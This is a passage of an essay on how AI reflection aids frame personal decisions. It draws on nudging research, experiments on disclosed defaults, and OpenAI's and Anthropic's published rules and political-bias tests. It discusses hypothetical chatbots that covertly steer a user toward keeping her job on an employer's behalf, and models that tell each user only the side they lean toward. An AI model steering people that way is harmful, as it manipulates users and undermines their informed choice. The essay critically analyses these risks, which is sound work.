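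A designer can limit some of these problems. The AI could ask the woman to describe the decision in her own words before showing her any framing, because afterwards she can't easily avoid borrowing from what she has read. It could then show the alternatives once, in random order, and return to them when it sums up. In between, it could ask ordinary questions about her answers and give both figures whenever a fact can be stated two ways.

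## Can users' endorsement justify a framing?

A designer who draws framings at random, or shows several side by side, still decides which framings to include. She could give users a say by treating a framing as acceptable only if they endorse it. Thaler and Sunstein apply a similar test to nudges, which they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". But users' judgments may differ depending on whether they make them before a conversation, during it or years later.

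### What "as judged by themselves" means

In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, the economist Robert Sugden (2016) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of a person's own judgment. One is what the person actually thinks, and the other is what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Sugden imagines Bill, who has eaten a high-fat diet for years and believes he eats sensibly. An expert may think that a better-informed Bill would eat less fat. But the real Bill has never considered his diet a mistake, so the expert can't claim that Bill wants a nudge.

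This reading also needs a way to tell which choices are errors, and Sugden thinks Thaler and Sunstein don't provide one. Because obesity is so harmful, they infer that obese people's reasoning must contain a faulty step, but they don't identify it. Even error-free choices might depend on the order of the food.

At other times, the phrase refers to people who know they are acting against their better judgment. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashews because his dinner guests were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. Sugden agrees that these guests wanted the outcome Thaler nudged them towards, but he thinks such cases are much rarer than those in which Thaler and Sunstein recommend nudging.

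Unlike the guests, the woman with the ailing father isn't giving in to a temptation. Her choice is rare and difficult, and Thaler and Sunstein consider such choices good candidates for nudges because people get little practice at them. But being inexperienced isn't the same as acting against one's own judgment, and a designer who steered her for this reason would be guessing what a wiser version of her would choose. The cashew story fits her only if she is about to resign by email after an argument, when she might well thank the chatbot the next morning for suggesting that she wait.

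### Five kinds of endorsement

"Endorsement" can mean at least five things, and they don't justify the same framings.

| Kind of endorsement | Example | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | Before the chat, she agrees that the AI may slow her down if she is about to resign in anger | Steering of that kind, while she can still withdraw her consent |
| Choosing one's own frame | She asks the AI to begin with her father, because she usually thinks only about money | Using that frame with her |
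| Accepting a disclosed frame | She reads that the pension opening keeps more people in their jobs, and carries on | The claim that nobody deceived her, if she understood the notice |
| Approving afterwards | A year later, she says the opening helped her | Some confidence that she doesn't regret it |
| What she would approve on reflection | The designer predicts that she would approve if she had more time and information | A provisional choice when nobody can ask her |

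How much her advance consent justifies depends on what she knew when she gave it. If she ticked a box agreeing to "personalized guidance", she didn't agree to an opening that keeps people at work. She should also be able to change her mind. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, uses an example from Philip Pettit. Someone who wants to eat less sugar gives their partner the key to the candy cabinet but can get it back on 24 hours' notice. The partner may refuse to open the cabinet, but the owner is still in control. Schmidt contrasts this with agreeing to an arrangement and then losing all further say in it.

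The last kind of endorsement is the weakest because it is a prediction, not something the woman has done. The judgment that experts attribute to Bill has the same problem. Designers can hardly avoid such predictions before a user has written anything, but should drop them once the user can answer for herself.

### Arranging one's own choices

Choosing one's own frame best answers a complaint about steering, since nobody else picks the direction. In Schmidt's variation on the candy cabinet, someone asks their partner to serve dinner on smaller plates and put fruit within easy reach. The philosopher Samuli Reijula and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig use "self-nudging" to mean using what one knows about choice environments to arrange one's own. Enoch thinks even this reduces autonomy somewhat, but the loss seems small if the person can undo the arrangement at any time.

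A reflection aid could easily offer something similar. The woman might ask it to start with the considerations she tends to avoid, or to give both figures whenever a fact can be worded two ways. She would probably choose differently from the designer at least sometimes, as Reflecti-Mate's users did.

Self-nudging works best for people who already know what they want, such as dieters. The woman opened the chat because she doesn't know whether she wants to leave her job, so she can't sensibly ask the AI to push her one way. She can choose how to think about the decision, but her choice might not help her. People tend to trust flattering chatbots, and she could pick a frame because it supports what she was already inclined to do. If she chooses the frame, she can't complain that someone imposed it on her, but her choice doesn't make it a good frame.

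The designer also keeps some influence over the choice. If the settings menu offers "practical" and "emotional" conversations, many people will pick "practical" because it sounds more sensible. Those who never open the menu will get the designer's default.

### Do people want others to steer them?

Sunstein regards this as an empirical question, and surveys in Europe and the United States have found majority support for many nudges. Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, looked more closely at what people were supporting, using online experiments with students at six universities in Germany, Israel and the United States.

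In one experiment, 1,117 students imagined that their employer offered a savings account with a good interest rate. Some could opt in to having 8% of their salary deposited automatically. Others learned that the government had required employers to make these deposits the default, and could opt out.

| | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would join if the choice was theirs | 74% | 79% | 78% |
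| Would stay in if the government made it the default | 42–55% | 68–70% | 60–65% |
| Disliked the government's default | 53% | 28% | 42% |

(The ranges come from two versions of the questionnaire, which asked the questions in a different order.)

Defaults usually raise the share of people who take an option, but here fewer students accepted the arrangement when it was the default. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that some students were reacting against pressure, which psychologists call reactance. The choice was hypothetical, though, and the questionnaire drew attention to the government's involvement. Real employees may never think about who set their default, and most would have to fill in a form to reject it.

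Even among students who would have joined on their own, 26% in Israel, 42% in the United States and 59% in Germany disliked the government's default. These students wanted the outcome but objected to how the government brought it about. So a designer can't show that users endorse a framing just by showing that they are happy with where it leads them.

Another experiment separated the goal from the method more clearly. Students considered a rule requiring workplace cafeterias to play background music that unconsciously leads people to eat more healthily. At most 4% in any country disagreed with the goal, but 31–45% disliked the music, and 55–67% preferred green labels on healthy food to the music even if the labels worked less well. However, when the choice was between listing healthy dishes first on menus and a nutrition app, only 21–37% would give up some effectiveness to have the app, and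 most students chose whichever worked better. People accept some influences on their choices, but many object to one they can't notice.

Arad and Rubinstein found that worries about manipulation and about where such policies might lead best explained the opposition. About half of the students who didn't oppose the music also worried about manipulation, so counting them as supporters hides much unease. When an employer rather than the government chose the music, opposition fell to between 14% and 25%, although in Germany the drop could have been due to chance. These results may not apply to AI reflection aids, because an AI company is neither an employer nor a government, and cafeteria music matters much less than a conversation about one's father.

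### Does a disclosed default still work?

Most experiments since 2009 have found that nudges still work when people are told about them, at least when the nudge is a default. The philosopher Luc Bovens had written that year that nudges "work best in the dark". If he was right, designers would have to choose between telling people about a nudge and having it work.

In one of the better-designed tests, which used real money, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much they would donate to a climate fund (*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, a working paper later published in 2018). Some students saw a button that donated €8, and some of these also read a notice about the button.

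| What students saw | Average donation |
|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 |
| €8 default | €3.24 |
| Default, and a notice that it might influence them | €2.49 |
| Default, and a notice that it was meant to encourage higher donations | €2.92 |
| Default, and a notice saying both | €2.85 |

Donations were lower with each notice than with the default alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Students who read the notices were no more likely to feel angry or pressured. Each group had only about 40 people, though, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect it if a notice had halved the default's effect. The result is least certain for the notice about influence alone, because donations in that group weren't clearly higher than with no default.

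In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled 117 comparisons of disclosed and undisclosed nudges from 23 publications. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more, by 0.12 standard deviations. Disclosure made no clear difference to how people saw the nudge or the organisation behind it.

The small advantage for disclosure may not be real. Two corrections for small-study bias reduced it to about zero, while a selection model raised it to 0.40. The advantage also disappeared when Bruns and colleagues used only studies that included a group without a nudge. In some experiments, the notice asked participants to help the researchers, which gave them another reason to comply. The safest conclusion is that disclosure usually doesn't weaken a default much. This conclusion may not apply to the wording of a conversation, since 88% of the effects involved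 defaults and nearly all the studies took place online or in a laboratory.

A more recent experiment suggests that people react differently to disclosure in ways the average doesn't show. *Nudging* (Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt, 2025) found no harmful effect of disclosure on average, but the effect depended on how long people took to decide. Lau's *When Nudges Speak Up* reports that the 623 participants decided how much of €10 to give to charity, and some read that the researchers had preselected the full amount to maximize donations. Among people who decided slowly, those who read this gave more (€5.73 against €4.20). But slow deciders who were especially prone to reactance were more likely to give nothing, particularly when the notice was in bold.

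### Is going along with a disclosed frame a form of endorsement?

If a default still influences people after they are told about it, they may agree with its aim, or the disclosure may have failed to free them from its influence. The results would look the same either way. Warning people about a biased autocomplete tool didn't stop it from shifting their opinions, and it would be odd to conclude that they had endorsed the bias.

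Many people also don't take in the notice. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviewed the experiments and found that often only half of participants or fewer could correctly answer simple questions about a notice's content. In two studies, about a third of people noticed that an option was preselected. Even when a notice pointed this out, only almost 60% noticed. Some people who go along with a disclosed nudge therefore don't know that they have accepted anything.

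The stakes were also low. Participants mostly gave away small sums or answered a few extra questions, often for researchers who would decide whether to pay them. Michaelsen thinks they may not have cared enough to object. A user who learns that a chatbot had been steering her toward staying in her job has much more reason to care.

In some of the studies Michaelsen reviewed, people thought worse of a nudge's designer when they learned about the nudge only afterwards, whereas telling them in advance made little difference. A company willing to steer its users therefore has a practical as well as a moral reason to tell them first.

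Suppose the woman reads this note above the chat: "We begin with your salary and pension because more people then stay in their jobs." If she understands it and continues, she can't say that the company hid its purpose. But she may have continued because she needed help that evening and had no other tool. Her acceptance shows only that she preferred the slanted chat to no chat. The designer could find out whether she prefers it to a balanced chat by offering both.

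### Approval that depends on how someone asks

Asking her directly also has a problem, because her answer may depend on how the question is worded. She might approve of an opening that "protects your financial security" and disapprove of one that "keeps people at work", although both phrases describe the pension opening. The designer could ask which description she prefers, but her answer to that may depend on wording too. Every endorsement is given under some framing, so if each one needed another endorsement to support it, the process would never end.

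Her view of the AI's opening also depends on what she has just been writing about. After several minutes on her pension, she may find it obvious that the AI should begin there, but the same opening may strike her as cold if she has been writing about afternoons with her father.

Users who approve of a framing long after the conversation are no longer swayed by its mood, but the steering itself may have produced their approval, just as an employee may come to prefer saving because her employer enrolled her in a retirement plan. Sunstein has acknowledged that designers might be engineering "the very judgment from which they are claiming authority".

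He divides nudges into those that help people get what they already want, those that help with self-control, and those that shape the preferences people later use to judge the nudge. For the last group, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what well-informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. Both suggestions are hard to apply to the woman, because informed people in her position choose differently depending on their families, finances and values.

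The philosopher L. A. Paul, who has written with Sunstein on this problem, is known for her work on experiences that change what a person cares about, such as becoming a parent. Years of caring for a dying father could easily change what the woman cares about, and so could ten more years in a job she takes pride in. Whichever she chose, she might later sincerely thank the designer for the opening that led her to it.

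The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that someone making such a choice should give weight to the values of her past, present and future selves, so that her future self's values alone do not decide it. But the future self who left would disagree with the one who stayed, and if Hausman is right about how people form preferences, the woman's present self may not have a settled view.

### A stricter rule

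A designer could instead count a frame as endorsed only if the person approves of it when asked under each of the rival frames. The regress is then not a problem, because if every way of asking she tries gets the same answer, she doesn't need a neutral one.

The woman might respond as follows if the AI could ask her about three openings, each time after a different framing of her decision:

| Opening | Asked after the father framing | Asked after the pension framing | Endorsed? |
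|---|---|---|---|
| Father only | Approves | Disapproves | No |
| Pension only | Disapproves | Approves | No |
| Both, with unpaid leave as a further option | Approves | Approves | Yes |

Here the rule selects the opening that includes both considerations. Whichever one she has in mind, she sees that the other matters too, so she approves of that opening. The rule would probably also support giving her both figures for her savings, since hearing one first is no reason to refuse the other.

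If the designer has only the two one-sided openings, neither passes the rule, so she can't claim the woman's authority for either. She would have to choose on other grounds, such as clarity, or toss a coin. The rule also doesn't settle the choice between two openings that both pass, such as balanced ones that differ only in which topic comes first.

The rule also doesn't determine whether she should leave her job. She might approve of the balanced opening every time and still lean towards leaving after one framing and towards staying after the other. She is approving how the AI presents the decision, which she can do long before she knows what to decide.

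The rule has practical problems as well. If she has already answered once, she may repeat herself to seem consistent. A company could avoid this by asking different users after different framings. Suppose 80% approve of an opening when asked after the father framing and 75% when asked after the pension framing. If the two groups are alike, the share who would approve both times is at least

80% + 75% − 100% = 55%.

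With a third framing under which 70% approve, the guaranteed share drops to 25%, though the true share could be as high as 70%. These figures describe users as a group, so they can't establish that any particular user endorses the opening.

Adding rival framings makes the rule harder to satisfy, so the designer's list matters here too. If the woman read a rival framing in which only a selfish daughter would think about money, she might reject any opening that mentioned her pension. That framing shouldn't count against those openings, but somebody has to exclude it. The designer could also leave out a fair framing under which her favourite opening would fail. And the rule covers only framings that people can try within a conversation, so it can't account for how ten years of work or care might change what the woman values.

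### Control over those who frame

Schmidt focuses on the institution that designs a nudge rather than the person who receives it. He is concerned with "alien control", which exists when someone has the power to influence another person's life and the person affected doesn't control that power. It can exist even if the influence does the person good, or if nobody ever uses the power. It therefore remains even when the person approves of a particular nudge.

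Schmidt thinks governments can nudge without alien control if they meet two conditions. Their nudges must be transparent enough that a watchful person could, with reasonable effort, spot one and understand its purpose. Citizens must also have democratic control, through elections, courts, regulators, and campaign groups that can challenge a policy after it takes effect. A citizen needn't approve of every nudge, just as she needn't approve of every traffic law, as long as she and others acting for her can contest them.

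This avoids some of the trouble with endorsement because it doesn't depend on what one person says at one moment. Some trouble remains, since public debates have frames too, and a long-standing policy may shape the opinions of the people who vote on it. But opponents in a public debate can offer rival framings, which a user alone with a chatbot usually doesn't have.

A private AI developer meets neither condition by default. Schmidt argues that companies generally keep their nudges opaque and answer mainly to shareholders. He finds customers' freedom to leave an inadequate check, because they can't leave over a nudge they haven't noticed. If they do leave, the company may not learn why, and may respond with more aggressive marketing. Effective nudges also bring in more business, so the market can reward nudges that customers would object to.

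A developer could meet the transparency condition at least partly by publishing its list of openings, the purpose of each and the measured effects. Users would find it harder to spot an instance of framing, because each sees only her own conversation. Schmidt allows that framing may be harder to detect than most nudges. Independent researchers could be the watchful people on users' behalf if the developer gave them enough conversations to examine.

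Democratic control is more difficult. A company could ask a panel of users to review its framings, but if it can ignore or dissolve the panel, users don't control the framings. A model's users may also live in dozens of countries and share no electorate. Schmidt proposes that elected governments contain private nudging by regulating companies' defaults, countering their nudges with public ones, or keeping enough oversight that the threat of regulation restrains companies. All three approaches could apply to an AI developer.

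But public control suits some decisions about framing better than others. Voters can reasonably forbid a company to secretly steer people on behalf of their employers. It would be much stranger for voters to decide whether the woman should hear about her pension or her father first. A majority might favour the pension opening because they would want to keep their own jobs, or because they expect to pay for her father's care only if she earns too little to help. Democratic control would make that opening legitimate in Schmidt's sense, but she would still have good reason to want a setting that let her change it.

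## What do published rules for AI require?

AI developers publish rules for their own models, and the US government sets conditions for the models it buys, though voters have little say in how a chatbot frames a private decision. The rules are mostly about politics. None of them determines whether a model should begin with the woman's pension or her father, but some restrict its reasons for choosing one over the other.

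OpenAI's rulebook is the Model Spec, which the company last rewrote on 29 October 2026. The new version groups the rules under five values, one of which is human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with an earlier version and found them similar in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude, dated January 2026, which relies more on character and judgment than on rules.

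### Whose agenda?

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has a rule headed "Don't have an agenda". It forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and it counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a way of steering. A one-sided emphasis frame can therefore break the rule even if every word is true. But the rule is about purpose, so if a model opens with the pension only because its training made that wording likely, it probably has no agenda in the relevant sense.

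OpenAI's rule against steering users toward an agenda also applies only when the agenda is the model's own. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer (a business that builds a product on OpenAI's model) tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. OpenAI marks a one-sided answer as correct and a neutral one as a violation, although it acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

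An employer who offered staff a career chatbot could probably instruct it in the same way to open with the pension. Under the 2025 rules, the model should not follow such an instruction without disclosing it if that would mislead the user, unless the developer has explicitly marked the instruction as confidential. In that case, the chatbot could refuse to tell the woman why it had begun with her pension. The employer might still be breaking OpenAI's separate usage policies, which prohibit some kinds of intentional deception.

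People who use ChatGPT directly have more protection. Under the 2025 rules, the model in ChatGPT must not let outside businesses introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also pledges not to use system messages, the background instructions it gives a model, to compromise objectivity there.

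Anthropic leaves a similar gap. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists how Claude should behave in political discussions on the company's own platforms, but a footnote says businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. So both companies set much tighter limits on their models' default behavior than on what a paying business may tell the models to do. This matters because the businesses may have the stronger motive to steer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gains much if the woman keeps her job, but her employer might.

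### Balance and opinions

On contested questions, both companies ask for balance and want their models to mostly avoid giving opinions. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should "assume an objective point of view" by default. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should generally give the relevant context without taking a stance, though it should plainly condemn slavery and genocide. When there are several significant views, it should present the strongest arguments for each, and give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

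Proportion is a workable standard for a question about vaccines, but it helps the woman much less, because no evidence establishes how much attention an afternoon with her father deserves compared with a month of pension contributions.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar list. Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral rather than loaded terms "where possible", and represent several perspectives where people lack empirical or moral consensus. It should also be able to describe each side's views in words that side would accept. The document compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people with opposing views and maintains professional reticence.

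The constitution also allows Claude to choose what to emphasise and to frame things compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The designer who opens with the pension to keep people in their jobs, and would rather they didn't know, would fail this test, but one who chose the same opening for its clarity would pass.

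The companies differ more on whether a model should challenge people. OpenAI's 2025 rules describe a "firm sounding board" that is willing to disagree with a user. One trait that Anthropic has trained into Claude for political topics is the belief that its role is "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs". This restraint is sensible when someone asks about abortion law, but in a reflection aid it would rule out some of the most useful questions, such as why the woman thinks it is selfish to want to keep her job.

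According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI updated its guidance in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The update may not cover a question that assumes "I'm selfish for wanting to keep my job," because that premise is a moral judgment and isn't clearly false or unsupported.

### What the rules say about personal decisions

The 2025 Model Spec has one example close to the woman's case. A user is no longer sure she likes her boyfriend and asks whether she should break up with him. OpenAI rejects the answer "Honestly? Yes." In the answer it approves, the model tells her only she can decide, and suggests thinking back to when things started to change and what felt different.

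The approved answer gives no advice, but its question frames the decision. Someone who thinks back to when things changed will probably start listing what has gone wrong. If the model had asked what she would miss about him, she would have listed different things. In its note on the example, OpenAI praises the answer for supporting the user's autonomy in a big life decision, but does not mention the effect of the question.

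The October 2026 version is more detailed. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against two kinds of model. One follows instructions literally or tries to win immediate approval, so it helps little in cases the user hadn't foreseen. The other "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and replaces the user's judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. The model may raise these things, but must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

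This is close to Sugden's complaint about experts who claim to know what a better-informed Bill would eat. It also allows the steering that is easiest to defend. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending, so if the woman is about to resign in anger, a model could suggest that she wait until morning.

But the angry email is an easy case. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. OpenAI also mentions that a user might come to see that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments". The woman has deep commitments to both her father and her own independence in old age, and either choice would be hard.

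### How developers check their models

In late 2025, both companies published automated tests of political bias. Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair came from opposing sides, such as one asking for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another asking for a defense of the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, counting a pair as even-handed if both answers were similarly helpful, deep and well supported. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

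| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |

Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the comparison had flaws even then. The Claude models had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic also used its own model to grade its competitors' models. To check the grading, it had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted an answer that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

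A more important limit is that Anthropic measures even-handedness by judging two answers together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% although only 35% of its answers acknowledged an opposing view. That is fine when someone has asked for a persuasive essay. But suppose a model gave the woman a strong case for leaving because she leaned that way, and gave a colleague in the same position an equally strong case for staying because he leaned the other way. The two answers would be even-handed as a pair, so a model that sides with whoever is asking could get full marks even though each person heard only one side.

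OpenAI's test looks at each answer separately. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each written in five versions that range from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
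- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one legitimate perspective more than others, unless the user asked for one side
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones, were the most likely to produce biased answers. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual answers showed signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions.

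The fourth kind of bias describes a one-sided emphasis frame well, and OpenAI recognises that an answer can be biased through what it emphasises or leaves out even when each fact in it is correct. It also reports that the reference answers it wrote to illustrate its own standard didn't score zero for bias. Perfect objectivity is therefore something to move towards, much as Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that the more features a test compares, the fewer models will pass. For instance, models would rarely pass a test that required both answers in a pair to include a word like "although" within the first ten words.

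Neither test measures how an answer affects its reader, and neither is about personal decisions. OpenAI's questions include everyday ones, such as whether young mothers are happy, but the grader scores answers only for political slant. Anthropic also tested only single answers to short prompts, whereas a reflection aid might influence someone over dozens of turns.

A developer could adapt both methods fairly easily by writing the woman's message twice, once leaning toward leaving and once toward staying, and checking whether each answer mentions the father, the pension and unpaid leave. This would catch a model that only repeats what the user already thinks, though it wouldn't show whether the order of the three matters.

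### What the US government will buy

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

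The order explains neutrality mainly in terms of what developers intend. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily find out about them. A slant that is unintended or that the developer discloses doesn't obviously violate this rule. The order also directs the government's budget office to let companies disclose such judgments through documents like system prompts and evaluations. The office issued guidance for agencies in December 2025.

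The order binds agencies and their suppliers, so it doesn't cover private conversations. It may still affect such conversations indirectly if companies train a single model for all their customers. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had to deal with the new purchasing rules at a time when complaints about bias could become a serious business risk.

The order's only example of a dogma is one associated with the political left, which may lead readers to suspect that the order isn't neutral. Someone who regards diversity programmes as basic fairness would say that it favours one side. People can dispute what the order treats as neutral, as they can any other baseline.

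### Random, several or endorsed?

The rules differ in how far they use the three criteria for choosing a presentation when no neutral one exists.

| | Random framing | Several framings | The user's endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Not required | The default when there are several significant views | Users can ask for a particular viewpoint |
| Anthropic's rules for Claude | Not required | Expected where people lack consensus | Claude will argue for most viewpoints on request |
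| US purchasing order | Not required | Not required | Ideological judgments are allowed if the user asks for them |

No published rule requires a random draw. The closest example is a joke in the 2025 Model Spec. When a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, it replies that it is flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on "yes", but an imagined coin flip is not a fair draw.

Both companies mostly rely on presenting several views side by side. OpenAI illustrates this with someone who asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The approved answer has one paragraph on each option and ends by offering more information about either. The answer is fair, but it still begins with adoption and the point that adopting "can save a life", a benefit that is hard to match in the paragraph on breeders.

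Users endorse a framing mainly through their requests and settings. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says people can adjust ChatGPT's tone and instructions, as a caregiver might do to get empathy and encouragement. It says these controls tailor how the model communicates facts without changing the facts. That is true of equivalence frames, but a model set to encourage a caregiver may well say more about the rewards of caring and less about the lost pension, so the user also gets different facts.

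OpenAI makes the same assumption in its 2025 rules when it asks for an objective point of view, as though the model could find one and report from it. Elsewhere in the rules, it is more realistic, calling refusal to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda" because silence implicitly endorses the status quo. By that reasoning, OpenAI already accepts that a model can't avoid influencing people by holding back.

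### Applied to the job and the parent

A model that imitated OpenAI's break-up example might begin like this:

> Only you can decide whether to leave your job. When did you first start thinking about it, and what was happening with your father then?

This respects the rule against answering for her, and it leads her straight to her father. A model that imitated the dog example would be more balanced:

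> Leaving would give you time with your father while he can still enjoy it, but you would lose your salary and part of your pension. Staying would keep your finances secure, but someone else would have to look after him. Would you like to think through either one?

This opening mentions both considerations, but it turns the decision into a choice between two options and drops unpaid leave. The 2025 rules about balance don't specify how many options the model should list or which to put first.

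If Claude applied Anthropic's political guidelines here, the result would be similar, but with more attention to vocabulary. "Leaving your job" is more neutral than "giving up your career" or "being there for your father". The US order would barely restrict the choice of first sentence. If she worked for a federal agency and used its career chatbot, the agency could have it open with her pension to help keep its staff, since wanting employees to stay is hardly a partisan or ideological judgment.

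Under the October 2026 Model Spec, the opening would depend on what she wrote. If she sent 400 words about her father and none about money, the pension would be an overlooked consequence, and the model would have a good reason to raise it. If she wrote only about money, it would have the same reason to ask about her father. In the first case, the model might use exactly the words that the steering designer would have chosen, but it would do so because of a gap in her account, which is a better reason than any preference about where she ends up. The model would have to distinguish what she has overlooked from what she has deliberately left out. Reflecti-Mate's users often had their own reasons for avoiding a topic, so the model would do well to ask.
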